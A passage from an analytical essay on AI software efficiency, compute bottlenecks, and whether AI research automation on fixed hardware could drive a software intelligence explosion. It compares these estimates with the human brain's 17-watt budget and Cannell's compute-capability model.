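| Changes that help about equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the top two rows account for 88% of the total. With a budget of only 10¹⁶ operations, the total saving might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better chips over a decade.

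The 352-fold figure is uncertain. It comes from extending a line fitted to very small models across several orders of magnitude, so a slight error in the slope would change it a lot. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is more secure, because the advantage already grew within the range that the experiments covered.

That pattern changes what the yearly rates of progress mean. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a company that trained the same kind of transformer every year, on a steadily growing budget, would appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, even though it had invented nothing new. Relative to an ordinary transformer, its yearly gain would be zero.

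But growing budgets can't explain why gpt-oss-20b did so much better than GPT-3 with about the same training compute. Anson Ho's estimate for that pair, 2-fold to 5-fold a year, comes to at least 32-fold over five years. GPT-3 was already a transformer, and the table's gains other than the switch to transformers multiply to only about tenfold. The rest must come from changes Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, such as better training data and reinforcement learning, or from tuning models to the exam.

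Software can still make a large difference without ever more hardware. If two labs each use 10²² operations, the one that uses transformers gets far more from them. The experiments suggest that a design needs a lot of computation before its advantage shows. A human brain probably has enough, since Cannell's figures, discussed below, imply about 10²³ synaptic operations by the age of 32.

### Cheap to run, expensive to discover

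A small model distilled from a large one can take very little computation to run, but somebody first had to train the large model, and before that to run the experiments that showed how. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats computation for experiments, for training and for running models as separate possible bottlenecks, and says that AI labs often devote a large part of their computation to experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

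Whether these earlier costs matter depends on how many answers they are spread over:

$$\text{computation per answer} = \text{running} + \frac{\text{student's training} + \text{teacher's training} + \text{experiments}}{\text{number of answers}}.$$

In an invented example, the teacher takes 10²⁵ operations to train, the experiments take a third of that, and the student takes 10²³. The student has 10 billion parameters and generates 1,000 tokens per answer, so each answer takes 2 × 10¹³ operations. If the student produces a trillion answers, the training and experiments add about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations to each, or 40% of the total. If it produces only a billion, they add about 670 times as many operations as generating the answer takes.

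Whether a very able mind could run on 17 watts depends only on the power it uses while running, and on that point distillation supports the software view. It doesn't support the further idea that someone could find such a mind with little computation. Improvements that grow with scale increase the computation needed for the search, because a method that gives a hundredfold gain in a large model may look unremarkable in a small one. Evolution has already done the corresponding search for human brains, and newborns inherit the result.

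### Longer thinking and the energy in an answer

AI systems can also get better answers by working for longer. With a given model and chip,

$$\text{energy per answer} \approx \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{token}} \times \frac{\text{joules}}{\text{operation}},$$

so a model that writes 15 times as many tokens before it answers uses roughly 15 times the energy.

A person can also put more energy into a problem without using more power, by thinking for longer. At a constant 17 watts, the brain uses about 10 kilojoules in ten minutes and 61 in an hour. A limit on the brain's power therefore doesn't limit the energy it can put into one answer, provided there is enough time. Someone who solves in ten minutes a problem that takes a colleague an hour uses a sixth of the energy at the same power.

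The returns to working longer usually diminish, as they did for Stockfish in the chess experiment. Better software shifts the whole curve, so that the same score takes less work. Among language models, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives figures for three systems with nearly the same score on its combined index, each at its highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
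|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 27,000 | $3.26 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 62,000 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | Not given | About $0.74 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scores one point lower than GPT-6 Astra and costs less than a quarter as much, which looks like a large shift in the curve. It is hard to tell from prices how much of that is an energy saving. Gemini 4 Argon generated more than twice as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra and still cost 40% less, but only because Google was offering a launch discount. When the discount ends, the same work will cost $3.98, even though the computation will not have changed.

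### Whether AI could improve itself on fixed hardware

The hardest test of the software view is to imagine that nobody adds any chips at all. If AI systems took over AI research, could they go on making better AI through software alone? Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think it is plausible, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

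Their argument depends on a number *r*, which says how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does the research, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work. Each doubling therefore takes

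$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, and the first doubling takes a month, the next takes three weeks and the one after that about two weeks. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress peters out.

Historical estimates of *r* range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that check logical conditions, with 1.4 for image recognition. Eth and Davidson raise the range to between 1 and 4 for current AI software, partly because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because all of the past progress happened while computing power was growing. Researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale, which they couldn't keep doing with fixed hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' findings strengthen this concern, because the largest savings they identified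 depended on increasing scale.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a bigger correction by assuming that computation accounts for about two thirds of research inputs and labour for one third. This divides the return to extra labour by about three, which puts *r* below 1.

How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics:

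$$F = \left[\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

*F* is the effective amount of research, *K* is the computation available for experiments, *L* is the labour of human or AI researchers, and γ sets the weight of each input. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation, a company minimising its costs will raise its computation per researcher by about σ%. With a fixed supply of chips, extra researchers can make up for the lack of computation if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the effective amount of research has an upper limit however many brilliant researchers join.

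With the two inputs weighted equally, and starting from equal amounts of each, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the present pace:

| σ | Fastest possible progress with the same chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the present pace |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

### Why the same data gave opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the staff, wages and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory results. With *K* as the raw amount of research compute, σ was 2.58, so researchers can replace computation fairly easily. σ fell to −0.10 when they instead counted near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the company's largest training runs. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would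 mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

The reason is that computation became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of one operation falls to a tenth, relative to wages, while the largest training run grows 1,000-fold, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much as before. Over the years in the data, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computation. Measured by the price of an operation, they were shifting their spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as people do when one thing can replace another. Measured by the cost of a full-size experiment, the same spending was going to something that was getting more expensive, which happens when people need a thing and have no good substitute for it.

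The data are too limited to choose between these. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level for every company in every year, and the near-zero result could be badly wrong if the real number varied.

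In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that could be run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and he thinks it didn't. He also distrusts estimates of σ from other industries, such as 0.7 for American manufacturing, because they come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed about twofold and they cover the effect of adding workers rather than using cleverer ones. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. His best guess for σ is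 between about 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year.

That guess relies heavily on intuition about researchers who don't exist yet. The most useful evidence is probably about whether small experiments predict large ones, and it is mixed. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, as Eth and Davidson note. Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's growing advantage in models that are tiny by current standards. But the advice that led DeepMind to make Gopher too large for its training text also came from small experiments, and researchers later traced the mistake partly to the experiments' small size. So small experiments can show how a method will scale, but a lab that relies on them may waste a very large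 training run.

Human labour could be a bottleneck too, even with unlimited chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers research in which AI can do a fraction α of the tasks and only people can do the rest. With *L* human researchers, research capacity can't exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}},$$

where σ now measures how well one research task can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half of the tasks, the most that unlimited computation can achieve is a fourfold increase. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is a hundredfold.

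### What Google DeepMind reported

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work. Argon had scored above the company's trend. The company credited this to more computation and organisational investment, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

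At the end of November, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of these models between 13 October and 18 November.

The two statements conflict less than the headlines suggest, because AI can help with designs, settings and training data without speeding up the whole process much, and the interview also covered models that came out after Argon. The October statement is more useful here because it attributes one score that beat the trend partly to more computation. Neither describes a company whose hardware stayed the same, so neither shows what software could do alone.

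### Cannell's model

Jacob Cannell goes further than any of these writers in tying ability to computation. In his model, the capability of a well-designed brain or AI system depends on how much computation went into its training:

$$P = C \times T,$$

where *C* is operations per second and *T* is the training time in seconds. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he puts the human brain at about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second and its training at 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. That makes 10²³ operations, which he thinks would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ on AI chips.

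To support the model, Cannell ranks animals and AI systems by *P*. He estimates 10¹¹ for a roundworm, 10¹⁷ for a honeybee, 2 × 10²² for a raven, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a human, and the order roughly matches what each can do. In 2022, he used the model to predict that AI would become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032.

This looks like the energy view in another form, since the number of operations is power multiplied by time and by operations per joule, but the model gives time the same importance as power. At 17 watts, 32 years of learning takes about 4,700 kilowatt-hours. A brain that could keep learning equally well for 64 years would double its *P* without using more power, so growing up slowly is a way to get more computation from a fixed power supply.

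The model fits so well partly because it covers 14 orders of magnitude, a range over which even a loose relation will rank a worm below a bee and a bee below a human. It explains much less within our species. On the earlier estimate, a person with an IQ of 160 has a brain about 8.6% larger than average, which would raise *P* by roughly the same amount, and it's hard to believe that this explains the difference between them and an average person. Gopher and Chinchilla also had nearly the same *P*, yet Chinchilla was clearly better. Cannell can fairly answer that the model covers only efficient systems and that Gopher wasn't one, but then *P* can't predict a system's capability until we know how good its software is, which is the point in dispute.

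### Whether software soon runs out of room

Cannell doesn't expect better software to improve AI much for long. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that programmers quickly find the best uses of each new generation of hardware and then have to wait for the next. He points to video games, where each new console made new kinds of game possible and developers reached its limits within a few years. He says nobody will ever get a modern game engine to run on an old Atari. He thinks AI is similar, because evolution and engineers have both searched widely and arrived at neural networks.

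Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would apparently have played much better on a 1997 home computer than the programs of the time. This doesn't fit the idea that software exhausts each generation of hardware within a few years, since the best program for that computer should then have appeared by about 2000. A modern video game engine has to do a great deal of arithmetic because it must draw a certain number of pixels many times a second, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for reasoning.

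Yudkowsky, whom Cannell quotes at length, expects far more room for improvement. Like Cannell's other critics, he thinks evolution has had too little time to refine the newest parts of the brain's software. He also argues that chips have an advantage because they can do a billion steps in a row each second, while a brain can do only about 100. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing the same operations one after another, but a parallel machine can't always speed up a task in which each step depends on the result of the last. So for some tasks, the chip should need fewer operations in total.

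Cannell replies that modern chips waste most of their circuitry unless they do many things at once, and that the most successful AI systems run on highly parallel processors. This is a good answer about energy, because one operation on a very fast serial processor can use more energy than one on a parallel chip, but it doesn't answer the point about the number of operations. Yudkowsky's argument, though, is about what a machine could do, and gives little reason to think a brain made of slow neurons could do better on 17 watts.

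### What carries over to brains

The AI evidence shows that minds in general can differ in what they can do while using the same amount of computation. It would be strange if brains were the only learning systems in which organisation and training made no difference.

The yearly rates don't apply to brains, partly because AI has been catching up with brains in some respects. Someone who hears 30,000 words a day for 20 years will hear about 220 million words, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, thousands of times as many. Eth and Davidson expect that the first AI systems able to do all AI research will have taken orders of magnitude more computation to train than a brain uses while growing up, and infer that AI training could still improve a lot. The same comparison suggests that brains already have some of the efficiency that AI developers are still looking for.

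A company can also copy a trained model's parameters onto a million machines, but no one can copy a person's synapses into someone else's head. Each child therefore has to spend decades learning everything again, mostly through language.

Whether people could make similar gains depends mostly on the kind of improvement. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale came from switching from LSTMs to transformers, which changed the basic design of the network. Engineers could do this because they could discard the old network and train a new one from scratch. Parents and teachers have to work with the cortex a child is born with. They can change the equivalents of an AI model's training data, the order in which it learns and the strategies it uses, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. Education may be able to do a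 good deal more on 17 watts if Ho is right that better data produced most of the recent gains in AI. If new architectures produced them, similar gains in people would require changing how the brain develops.
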